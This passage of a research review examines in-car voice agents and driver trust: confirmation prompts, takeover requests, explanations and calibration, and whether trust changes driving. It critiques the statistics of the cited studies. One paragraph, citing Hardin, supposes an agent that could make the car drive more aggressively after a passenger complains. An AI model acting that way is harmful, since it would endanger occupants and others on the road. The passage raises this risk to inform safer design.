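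A good refusal should also tell the driver what to do next. In the defrost example, the agent with Wu's guidance said it couldn't turn on the defrost properly without a fan control. A driver with a foggy windscreen needs to be told to turn up the fan by hand, but the agent didn't suggest this.

The agent can ask the driver for confirmation before it acts. This works best if the question includes the detail that might be wrong. "Shall I go to Lukas Bergheim at Rosengasse 11 in Ulm?" lets the driver notice the wrong person or town, while "Shall I start the route?" does not. Confirmation is less useful for facts, because a driver who asks for the speed limit can't confirm the answer.

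Confirmation takes more attention than most of the other remedies because the driver has to reply. Suppose an agent gets 5 of every 100 actions wrong, each confirmation takes five seconds, and the driver catches four of the five errors. Confirming all 100 actions then takes 500 seconds, or about two minutes per error prevented. That is worthwhile to avoid sending an email to the wrong person, but not to avoid playing the wrong song. If the agent asks about everything, drivers may also start to say yes without listening and catch fewer errors.

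The people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed after their experiment made much the same distinction. They wanted the agent to check with them about contacts and emails, but to choose a McDonald's without asking. They also agreed that it should ask when a request was ambiguous, however much they trusted it. Current models are fairly good at identifying which actions need confirmation. The three commercial models that Afroze and colleagues tested selected confirmation in 16 to 19 of the 20 scenarios that called for it. They were less good at identifying when drivers should use the controls themselves, for example to turn off lane assistance at high speed, and were correct in 13 to 17 of the 20 scenarios of this kind.

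### Saying less as the agent proves reliable

Announcements and confirmations become tiresome when an agent is usually right. Karlsson's *Bilförarna blir galna* ("Drivers are going mad", September 2026) reported complaints that Gemini talks too much in Android Auto. Many of the people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted an agent to explain a lot at first and less as they came to trust it. Some wanted a way to mute it, particularly when they had music on or passengers in the car. Kirmayr and colleagues recommend reducing detail over time and bringing it back for requests that are new, ambiguous or important.

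An agent that gradually said less would take up less of drivers' attention, but the evidence for this design is what people said they wanted after about an hour in a mock-up. Nobody in the experiment used such an agent, so the results can't show whether drivers would still notice errors.

The car would also need a way to estimate how reliable the agent is. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest using signs such as how often drivers accept, correct or interrupt the agent. But drivers also accept wrong answers when they don't notice the mistake. If the agent then says less, drivers will have fewer chances to catch errors and will correct it less often, so it will seem even more reliable. To avoid this, carmakers could check a sample of answers against the car's data rather than relying on drivers' reactions.

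The amount of detail should also depend on the task. An agent that has played the right song 200 times can play the next one without comment, but it should still name the address before it starts a route. After an update, the agent should give more detail again, at least for the functions that have changed.

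## How do voice agents affect trust when the car drives itself?

When a car drives itself, the driver must decide when to rely on it, and a voice agent may provide much of the information for that decision. It may explain why the car is braking, warn of fog ahead or issue a takeover request. A driver who overtrusts a Level 2 car may stop watching the road. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away, so the signs of overtrust are instead falling asleep, ignoring a takeover request or responding to one too late.

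According to *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), Level 3 systems typically give drivers four to seven seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 130 to 230 metres in that time.

Takeover requests also make trust harder to interpret. A driver who takes over when asked is complying with the voice but no longer relying on the automation. A driver who refuses may distrust the voice, or may trust the car enough to expect it to drive safely without help.

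### When the voice gets details wrong

In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one robot announced what was happening and immediately gave the reason. The other announced only what was happening, and drivers could say "more information" up to twice to hear the rest. Both robots spoke prewritten lines, so neither could hold a conversation.

The published test results imply that the drivers' nine refusals were divided like this, with 60 takeover requests in each cell:

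| Speaking style | Robot always accurate | A third of the information false |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given at once | 2 refusals | 3 refusals |
| Reason only on request | 0 refusals | 4 refusals |

Taylor and colleagues found that the robot's reliability significantly affected compliance only when the robot gave its reasons on request (p = 0.035). They conclude that hearing the reasons at once led drivers to overtrust the unreliable robot. But drivers refused the unreliable robot about equally often in both styles. The results differed mainly because drivers with the accurate robot refused twice when it gave its reasons at once and never when it gave them on request. Practice might also explain the change, since every driver heard the reasons-at-once style first. The significant result compares four refusals from 15 drivers with the unreliable robot to none from 15 with the accurate one. An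 exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.10.

Obeying the unreliable robot was also probably not overtrust. The takeover requests came when the automation had reached its limits, for example at roadworks or in fog, so taking over was the right decision even if one detail was false.

Drivers with the unreliable robot noticed its errors, rating its accuracy at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the accurate one. They also took about 0.9 seconds longer to take over (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 1.8 seconds), but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.17). Perhaps these drivers doubted what the robot said but still trusted the car, which drove equally well in both groups. The questionnaire can't show whether this is so because it covered trust in the robot and the car together.

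Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred to hear the reasons at once, although some found the messages long or distracting. Those who preferred to ask liked the shorter messages and the sense of control. Nine drivers never asked for more information, and only three did so for more than four of the events. Because drivers asked so rarely, the unreliable robot had fewer chances to say something false when it waited for questions.

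Zieger and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, tested 48 students with the same two models of robot and the same error rate. The students first wrote for 12 minutes about something that had made them happy or angry, or about what they had done the day before. Each student then rode once with an accurate robot and once with an unreliable one. The robots again spoke prewritten lines, and the students could not ask them questions.

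Some of the false details in this experiment were important. In one scenario with roadworks ahead, the accurate robot said the obstacle was a quarter of a mile away, and the unreliable one said it was three miles away. At 100 km/h, a car would take about 14 seconds to cover the first distance and nearly three minutes to cover the second. A driver who believed the unreliable robot had no reason to hurry, so a slow takeover could be a sign of trust in the voice rather than doubt. If Taylor's robots made similar mistakes about distance, trust could also explain some of the delay in that experiment.

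Takeovers took an average of 3.52 seconds with both robots, so Zieger and colleagues did not reproduce the delay that Taylor's team found. They also found no significant difference in compliance, but those figures are hard to interpret because some averages exceed the three requests drivers received on each ride.

| Trust rating (1 to 7) | Accurate robot | Unreliable robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
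| Jian scale | 4.89 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.75 | 4.37 | 0.05 |
| Affective trust | 2.39 | 2.33 | 0.66 |

Cognitive trust fell most, as expected if it reflects competence, but the result is borderline. The paper's title is about affective trust, but neither reliability nor mood significantly changed scores on the full affective trust scale. The title's claim rests on single statements from that scale. For example, happy students agreed more strongly that they and the robot had made a "considerable emotional investment" in their working relationship when the robot was accurate than when it was unreliable. With several statements each tested for several effects, one such result could easily occur by chance.

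The writing task also did little to make people happy. The "happy" group rated its happiness at 4.4 out of 7 afterwards, not significantly more than before and slightly less than the neutral group had reported at the start. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how happiness affects trust. Anger did rise, from 1.1 to 3.1.

Mood may matter more for attention. When the simulator paused, the happy group answered 52% of questions about the traffic correctly, compared with 72% for the angry group and 71% for the neutral group. But the happy group was hardly happier than the others, so its 16 members may simply have been less attentive drivers. The robot's accuracy made almost no difference to the answers.

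### How trust changes during a drive

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University in 2019 tracked trust in a Level 3 car from one event to the next. The car used a display and sounds rather than a voice agent, so the results concern only trust in the automation.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove along a motorway, and they rated their trust after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. The car also issued takeover requests. For about half the group, it developed a fault midway, signalled the problem and stopped safely at the side of the road. The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether knowing about faults in advance helped. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors, and they also experienced a fault during practice.

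| Event | Trust before (1 to 7) | Just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Fault, first experiment (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request, no earlier fault (15) | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second takeover request, after an earlier fault (16) | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Fault, second experiment, no advance information (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
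| Fault, second experiment, advance information (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust rose gradually when no fault occurred, from 4.88 to 5.72 in the first experiment. A single fault lowered it only briefly. This quick recovery was reasonable because the car handled the fault safely, but trust might not recover as quickly after a near-miss. Trust did not recover after the second takeover request, but people rated it only once after that, so it may have needed more time.

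A takeover request lowers trust even though the car is working as designed. This drop may be good calibration, since the driver has just learned about a situation the car can't handle.

Advance information seemed to prevent the drop in trust after a fault. Trust before the main drive was about the same with the information (5.19) as without it (5.33), so the information did not lower trust in the car beforehand. But the groups were small, and the researchers tested the drop within each group, not whether the groups differed. People who had the information had also already experienced a fault, so either the information or that experience could explain the result.

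Steadier trust is also not necessarily better calibrated. If advance information had taught people to allow for faults, they might have started with less trust. Their initial trust was not significantly lower, so the information may have made them more tolerant of faults rather than more realistic about how often faults would happen.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* followed 26 students through four takeovers in a simulated Level 3 car. A recorded voice announced that the automated mode was turning off, but the car had no conversational agent. While the car drove itself, the students tapped targets on a tablet as fast as they could.

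Trust rose over the first three takeovers and then levelled off. Students who began with low trust gained 1.37 points on a 7-point scale, about twice as much as the other students. Part of that difference would have occurred anyway, because people whose first rating happens to be unusually low tend to give a higher one next time. The paper treats the rise as calibration, but the study did not vary the automation's reliability, so the students might have been learning how good the car was or becoming overconfident.

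As trust rose, the students hit targets faster, and their takeover times did not change significantly. The 90% confidence interval for the change between the first and last takeover runs from 0.2 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower. Half a second is small compared with a seven-second warning but matters more with a four-second one. Every student did the four takeovers in the same order, so practice could have hidden any delay that greater trust caused.

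Students who trusted the car more also tended to hit more targets (a correlation of 0.43). The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 26 people has a p-value of about 0.03. The analysis may have treated each student's four results as coming from four different people, which would explain the lower figure. The evidence for the link is therefore weaker than the reported p-value implies, and it doesn't show that trust caused the better performance.

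### Chatty agents at different levels of automation

Virginia Tech (2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people rode in a simulated fully automated car. The voice agents gave the same information in either a formal or a conversational style. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the formal voice announced, "Jaywalker ahead", while the conversational one asked, "Are you okay?" and explained that a man had suddenly popped out. "Conversational" here refers to the wording, not an ability to converse. This style made the agent seem warmer and more likeable, as did giving it a robot body.

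*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* tested the same styles with 24 young drivers in a conditionally automated car. Drivers preferred the conversational style and drove better with it.

*Pairing in-vehicle intelligent agents with different levels of automation* (2024), by Wang, Lee and Jeon, covers three simulator experiments with 73 people at different levels of automation. At lower levels, people kept a steadier lane position with a chatty agent. At higher levels, they spent more time on visual distractions, which is harmless in a Level 5 car but dangerous at Level 2. The benefits of a robot body were clearest at Level 5, where people had no driving to do.

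"Jaywalker ahead" takes about a second to hear, and the chattier version takes three or four. The extra time hardly matters when the car is dealing with the pedestrian itself, but the chattier version would use up most or all of a four-second takeover warning. Designers could use a chatty style to describe what the car has just done and a terse one for takeover requests.

A voice agent may also improve takeovers without affecting trust, by keeping drivers awake. Cockram and colleagues cite a follow-up to the simulator experiment, in which an agent played recorded messages every three minutes. Drivers who had the agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. An agent that makes drivers trust the automation more could still improve takeovers by keeping them alert, so researchers who measure only trust and takeovers could wrongly attribute the improvement to trust.

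### Does explanation improve calibration or only raise trust?

Explanations could help drivers calibrate their trust by showing them how the car interprets the road. If the agent announces that the car is braking for a pedestrian and the driver sees only a litter bin, the driver learns that the car can mistake a bin for a person. But a plausible reason can also make a bad decision sound sensible, particularly to a driver who has been looking at a phone.

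Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations reduced the loss of trust that low reliability would otherwise cause. This is a concern because calibrated trust should fall when reliability is low. They also cite a target-recognition task in which people who got more information about an automated assistant performed best when it was reliable and worst when it was not. Other research they review found instead that more information reduced the harm from low reliability.

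The messages drivers trust most may not be the ones that help them drive most safely. Zieger and colleagues describe an experiment that compared messages telling drivers how the car would act, why it would act, or both. Drivers trusted the car most and felt least anxious when they heard only why. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also made them most anxious, possibly because they had more to take in.

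A voice agent does not seem to need to explain everything to keep passengers' trust, at least when nobody has to take over driving. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode as passengers in a fully automated car in virtual reality while they watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, a recorded voice described every event immediately. On others, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. People found the selective agent much less intrusive and its timing more appropriate, but trusted both agents about equally.

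Few experiments have tested generative agents that explain an automated car's actions. The experiment with ELI, the agent that explained what a simulated car planned to do, did not vary how well the car drove, so it can't show whether the explanations helped people recognise poor driving.

Telling drivers about the car's limits looks more promising for calibrating their trust than explaining its actions. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites a 2013 experiment in which drivers who could see how uncertain the car was trusted it less and took over faster than other drivers. A voice agent could convey this uncertainty by warning that heavy rain is making the lane markings hard to detect. If the warning came before the car needed help, the driver would have more than a few seconds to put the phone away.

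The evidence that explanations raise or protect trust is better than the evidence that they calibrate it. To show calibration, researchers would have to vary both how well the car drives and what the agent says about it. Taylor's and Zieger's teams varied only the agent's accuracy, and the Ulm researchers varied the car's performance but had no agent.

### Does trust in the voice carry over to the car?

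A driver who finds an agent friendly and accurate may assume that the car drives well too. The University of Michigan research gives this some support, but only among people watching videos, whose cognitive trust in a self-driving car could rise when the voice resembled their own.

*Team at Your Service* (Wintersberger, 2023) provides the best evidence against a strong carry-over. Participants supervised a simulated Level 2 car while reading and talking to agents in it. Wintersberger gave different subsystems their own agents to help participants judge each subsystem separately. This did not improve calibration, as measured by trust ratings, monitoring and driving behaviour. But participants already distinguished well between the subsystems, so separate agents could add little. They based their overall trust mainly on how the car drove, not on the agents.

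That result may not apply at Level 3. Wintersberger's participants were supposed to watch the road, so they could see how well the car was driving. A Level 3 driver who is reading email might have little to base their trust on except what the voice reports. Carry-over is therefore probably most likely when drivers pay least attention to the road, which is also when they most need an accurate view of the car's limits.

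People may also judge the voice agent by how the car drives. Wang, Lee and Jeon found that the level of automation affected how intelligent people thought the agent was. If drivers credit the agent for smooth driving, they might believe it too readily when it answers a question about tyre pressure. The comparison is not conclusive, because the levels may have differed in other ways, such as their participants or tasks.

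Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, argues that many agents give people the wrong idea about how the agent is connected to the driving system. An agent may speak as though it were the car while only observing the car's behaviour from outside. If someone asks why the car braked, it can offer a reasonable guess but doesn't have access to the real reason. A better-connected agent might receive some information from the driving system, such as which parts of the camera image influenced a decision. The most closely connected agent would be part of the driving system itself.

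Connecting the voice agent more closely to the driving system would make its explanations more accurate but create a new risk. Hardin points out that if the agent could influence the driving, a passenger who complained about the car's caution might cause it to drive more aggressively. An agent that can report what the car is doing but cannot change how it drives would avoid this problem.

Hardin also worries that people who discover the gap may feel betrayed, as if someone had taken credit for another person's work. Nobody seems to have tested how people react. Hardin proposes telling some participants during a drive how closely the agent is connected to the driving system, and measuring their trust and sense of risk before and after.

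A fuller experiment would also independently vary how well the car drives and how accurate the agent's explanations are. Drivers would rate the voice and the car separately, and researchers would record where they looked and how they handled takeovers. Distrust of the voice would have spread to the car if false explanations of good driving made people take over unnecessarily. Trust would have spread if accurate explanations made people slower to take over when the car drove badly, which is more dangerous.

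## Does trust itself change how people drive?

Trust in a voice agent probably affects how people drive, but no experiment has isolated its effect. Trust and driving often change together, as they did when researchers made agents less accurate. The change in trust may have influenced driving, or accuracy may have influenced each of them separately.

### How trust could affect driving

Drivers who trust an agent may use it more, follow its advice more, or check it and the road less. Each of these changes can make driving safer or more dangerous.

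A driver who trusts voice control may use it instead of the touchscreen, but may also use it for things that could have waited until they parked. In the highway tests of a 2013 Chevrolet, making a call took drivers' eyes off the road for 13.6 seconds by hand and 3.3 seconds by voice. A driver who makes one call by hand on each trip would look away for about 10 fewer seconds by switching to voice. But if voice makes calling seem so easy that the driver makes five calls, the total rises to 16.5 seconds, more than for the single call by hand.

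Following an agent's advice more closely helps when the advice is right, such as when the agent correctly warns of stopped traffic, and does harm when it is wrong, such as when the agent says there is room to overtake and there isn't.

Drivers usually check a voice agent by glancing at a screen, so a driver who trusts its spoken directions can keep their eyes on the road. However, they might then miss that the agent has chosen the wrong town. Trust is more clearly dangerous when it leads drivers to check the road less, at least if they are steering and rely on the agent to warn them of every hazard.

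Trust can affect driving in opposing ways that cancel out. If it makes drivers look at the screen less but follow more wrong advice, a study that measured only collisions might find no effect, even though trust had changed drivers' behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure each behaviour separately.

### Glances while entering an address by voice

In *A Link Between Trust in Technology and Glance Allocation in On-Road Driving*, Geitner, Sawyer and colleagues analysed data from the 80 drivers in the same highway tests, half of whom drove a Volvo. Before driving, the drivers rated their trust in technology in general, in established car technology such as airbags, and in new car technology. They later entered two addresses by voice while driving on the highway. Most had never used a car's voice system.

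The table shows how trust in new car technology correlated with what drivers did while entering the addresses. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Behaviour | Volvo | Chevrolet |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to enter an address | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Share of time looking at the screen | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Glances per minute in any direction | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Glances per minute at the screen | 0.43 | 0.08 |
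| Glances at the screen longer than two seconds, per minute | −0.33 | 0.06 |

People with more trust in new car technology moved their eyes between the road, mirrors and screen more often in both cars. In the Volvo, they also looked at the screen more often but took fewer long glances at it. These four correlations were significant, and the other six in the table were not. Trust in established car technology was not significantly related to any of the measures. Trust in technology in general was significantly related only to shorter entry times in the Chevrolet (−0.31).

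Geitner and colleagues tested 30 correlations, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. None of the five significant ones would remain so after a strict correction for 30 tests. The correlation with glances in any direction is the most convincing because it appeared in both cars. But frequent glances could mean that drivers were keeping track of the traffic or dividing their attention, and Geitner and colleagues did not relate the glances to how well people drove.

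In a University of Massachusetts dissertation, *Factors Affecting Drivers' Off-Road Glance Behavior While Interacting with In-Vehicle Voice Interfaces*, Zhang (2021) analysed a similar task with 144 other drivers in three newer cars. While entering an address, they looked away from the road ahead for an average of 18 seconds, spread over 24 glances. Zhang expected drivers who trusted technology more to look away less, but they looked away more. In the first statistical model, the correlation between trust and looking away was 0.23 (p = 0.009). That model fitted the data poorly, so Zhang revised it. Trust still predicted looking away (p = 0.016) after allowing for age, sex, past use of voice systems and confidence with technology.

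This result mostly concerns long glances, because Zhang combined four measures into one score and the number of glances over two seconds dominated it. Drivers took only about three such glances for every ten addresses they entered, so a few drivers may have strongly influenced the result.

The effects of trust and confidence with technology are also hard to separate, because people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other (a correlation of 0.77). In the revised model, a higher trust score predicted more looking away (a coefficient of 0.058), while greater confidence predicted less (−0.054). The model therefore predicts almost the same amount of looking away for an average driver and one who scores a point higher on both.

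Both analyses concern voice systems, but neither measured how much drivers trusted the voice system itself. Zhang suggests that this may explain the unexpected result. A person can trust technology in general but doubt that a particular car will understand a street name. Neither analysis shows clearly whether trust makes drivers look away from the road more or less.

### Use and compliance

*An Exploration of Predictors of Adoption and Use of In-vehicle Voice Control* (Chakraborty, 2020) surveyed 198 drivers in the United States and Canada who used voice control. Drivers who found voice control easy to use and useful had a better attitude toward it, and those with a better attitude reported using it more. Ease of use predicted attitude more strongly than usefulness did. How often people used voice assistants outside the car did not significantly predict attitude.

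The survey can't show how much trust itself mattered, because only one of the five attitude questions was about trust. The others were about whether the system was accurate, reliable and dependable, and how happy people were with it. Chakraborty also left out people who did not use voice control, the group most likely to distrust it. And because everyone answered all the questions at the same time, frequent use might have improved people's attitude, rather than a good attitude leading them to use the system more.

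Research on other kinds of automation suggests that trust is a poor predictor of how much people rely on a system. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed experiments that measured both. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from only six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) similarly concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

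A low correlation doesn't rule out an effect. Trust ratings are imprecise, which makes correlations smaller, and other influences can hide the effect of trust. In Patton's own experiments, which did not involve driving, people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves.

People may also obey a voice they hardly trust. *Effectiveness and User Perception of an In-Vehicle Voice Warning for Hypoglycemia* (Bérubé, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice agent that warned drivers with type 1 diabetes about low blood sugar, which can impair attention and vision. The researchers first tested an early version, which warned about low fuel, on ten healthy people in a simulator. They then tested a blood-sugar warning on 18 people with diabetes in the simulator and 20 in a real car on a closed track. They deliberately lowered the track drivers' blood sugar,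 and an instructor sat beside them as they drove.

Everyone complied in all three tests. Average trust among people with diabetes was 3.1 out of 5 in the simulator. In the real car, it was 1.4 for the nine people who heard one version of the warning and 2.3 for the eleven who heard a shorter one. Yet drivers stopped sooner in the real car, after an average of about 15 seconds, compared with about 23 in the simulator. Bérubé and colleagues suggest that they stopped sooner because the track had no traffic.

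The trial shows that low trust doesn't always prevent compliance. It can't show whether trust makes compliance more likely, because everyone complied. Bérubé and colleagues suspect that participants complied because they were in an experiment, where they expected a warning and had no reason to ignore it. A driver who is late for work might ignore one.

### Watching the road in an automated car

Studies of automated cars provide better evidence that people check less when they trust more, though they concern trust in the driving system rather than a voice agent. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31), but this average comes from only three correlations, two of them from the same 35 people. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers in a high-trust group spent more time watching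 videos than those in a low-trust group, who looked at driving-related areas more often.

When Ebinger and colleagues made a simulated drive riskier, trust fell and drivers watched the road more on average, but everyone did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order does not explain the results, because people usually trust automation more as they gain experience. However, these averages don't show that the drivers who lost the most trust also watched the road the most. Ebinger and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two that did not.

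After the car swerved out of its lane, drivers soon returned to watching about as much video as before, but their trust seemed to take longer to recover. If trust alone determined how much they watched the road, both should have recovered together. But this comparison used eye movements from only 19 drivers, so it could have missed a slower change.

Some researchers infer trust from behaviour, which makes it impossible to test whether trust affects behaviour. *Do you trust me?* describes people who rode in a test car that made sudden evasive manoeuvres. Most did not intervene, which the paper takes as evidence that they trusted the car, although nobody asked them whether they did. They might instead have been too surprised to act.

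### Why trust and driving can change together

A more accurate voice agent can increase drivers' trust and also improve their driving. Suppose drivers with an accurate agent rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and make two mistakes per trip, while drivers with an inaccurate agent rate theirs at 4 and make four mistakes. If researchers combined the groups, they would find that drivers with more trust made fewer mistakes, but this may be only because the accurate agent gave better directions. To find out whether trust also mattered, they would have to compare drivers who had different levels of trust but used equally accurate agents.

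Other features of an agent can have the same effect. Drivers in the ChatGPT experiment may have felt closer to the agent and driven more steadily because they could talk to it, without either change causing the other. Differences between drivers can also mislead. For example, experience may make a driver both trust new technology more and drive better.

A good drive can also raise trust. If an agent warns of a queue that the driver has already seen, the driver may still credit the agent for a smooth stop. In Zhang's analysis, drivers who looked away less while entering an address had slightly better attitudes afterwards (a correlation of −0.18). The attitude measure included whether the drive had changed their trust in new car technology. Geitner and colleagues asked about trust before the drive, which rules out this explanation but not the influence of experience or age.

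### What mediation analysis assumes

Researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of a voice agent's accuracy on driving is due to trust. They first estimate how much accuracy changes trust, then how strongly trust is related to driving among people whose agents are equally accurate, and multiply the two estimates.

Suppose a more accurate agent raises drivers' trust by one point and reduces their mistakes by two per trip. Suppose also that, among drivers with equally accurate agents, each extra point of trust is associated with 0.5 fewer mistakes per trip. The analysis would then attribute 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the two avoided mistakes, or a quarter of the improvement, to trust.

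That conclusion is correct only if the relationship between trust and driving is causal. Even if researchers randomly assign the agent's accuracy, they do not randomly assign drivers' trust in it. If experienced drivers trust the agent more and also make fewer mistakes, the effect of experience will look like an effect of trust. The conclusion also depends on trust having changed before driving did, which is doubtful if drivers rated their trust only after they parked.

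A simple mediation analysis also assumes that trust has the same effect however accurate the agent is. This is unlikely for voice agents, because trust should improve driving when the agent is accurate and worsen it when the agent is not. These effects could cancel out, leading the analysis to find an average effect of zero. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the effect of trust separately at each level of accuracy.

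Patton cites several mediation analyses that found that trust explains part of the effect of reliability on how much people depend on automation. These findings are consistent with trust changing behaviour, but they depend on these assumptions.

### An experiment that could answer the question

A better test would hold the agent's words, voice and accuracy fixed and change only what researchers tell drivers about its reliability. For example, every driver could hear the same 40 recorded statements, 30 right and 10 wrong. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the drivers that the agent is right 90% of the time, and the rest that it is right 60% of the time. If the first group trusted the agent more and drove differently, the agent's accuracy could not be the reason.

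Researchers would need to record responses to right and wrong statements separately. Suppose drivers who expect 90% accuracy follow 27 right statements and 7 wrong ones, while those who expect 60% follow 21 right statements and 3 wrong ones. Greater trust has then led drivers to follow six more right statements and four more wrong ones. The less trusting group would do better overall if following a wrong statement is more than 1.5 times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

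*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment outside driving in which people did not learn whether an AI assistant's answers were correct. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row then persuaded them 89% of the time, and one that had been right four times persuaded them 90% of the time. An overall persuasion rate would not show that people failed to tell the two assistants apart. Drivers also often don't find out whether a voice agent was right.

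The researchers should also record glances and braking, and ask about trust during the drive. They would need about 64 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a larger sample than in most experiments on voice agents. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends repeated observations and argues that what people later delegate and monitor is better evidence of reliance than favourable ratings.

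Even this experiment would not change trust alone. Drivers who hear that an agent is often wrong may check it because they think the researchers want them to. Researchers could address this by changing trust by another method and seeing whether driving changes in the same way. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues varied what they told 519 online participants about an automated car's reliability and its maker's reputation. The participants did not drive, but researchers could use the same method in a simulator.

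Barg-Walkow and Rogers used a design close to the proposed one, though not in driving, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. They told people that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. People who expected 60% continued to underestimate it throughout experiments lasting two and four days, while those who expected 90% had accurate views after the first day. The groups still used the aid in much the same way, which suggests that beliefs about reliability can change without much effect on behaviour.

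A simulator experiment with 40 people in a Level 3 car found a larger effect. Before a 17-minute drive, some people read an introduction meant to raise their trust in the car and others read one meant to lower it. The higher-trust group looked at the road less and took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over when they had to avoid a collision. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the lower-trust group. If each group had 20 people, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02).

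This is the strongest evidence here that changing trust can change safety, but it concerns an automated car rather than a voice agent. The introductions might also have changed behaviour by making people more or less alert, rather than by changing their trust. Puzzlingly, the higher-trust group had higher odds of overruling the car when taking over was optional.

Chakraborty planned a simulator experiment that would have come closer for voice agents. Twenty-four people would have driven with a voice system that carried out 60% of their commands correctly on every drive. On two of the drives, it would have failed during background noise, and on one of those it would have told the driver that noise was making it less accurate. Comparing those two drives would have shown whether the notice changed driving and acceptance when accuracy stayed the same. The university stopped the experiment in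 March 2020 because of the pandemic, after one paid participant had taken part. The experiment would also have tested failed commands rather than wrong advice.
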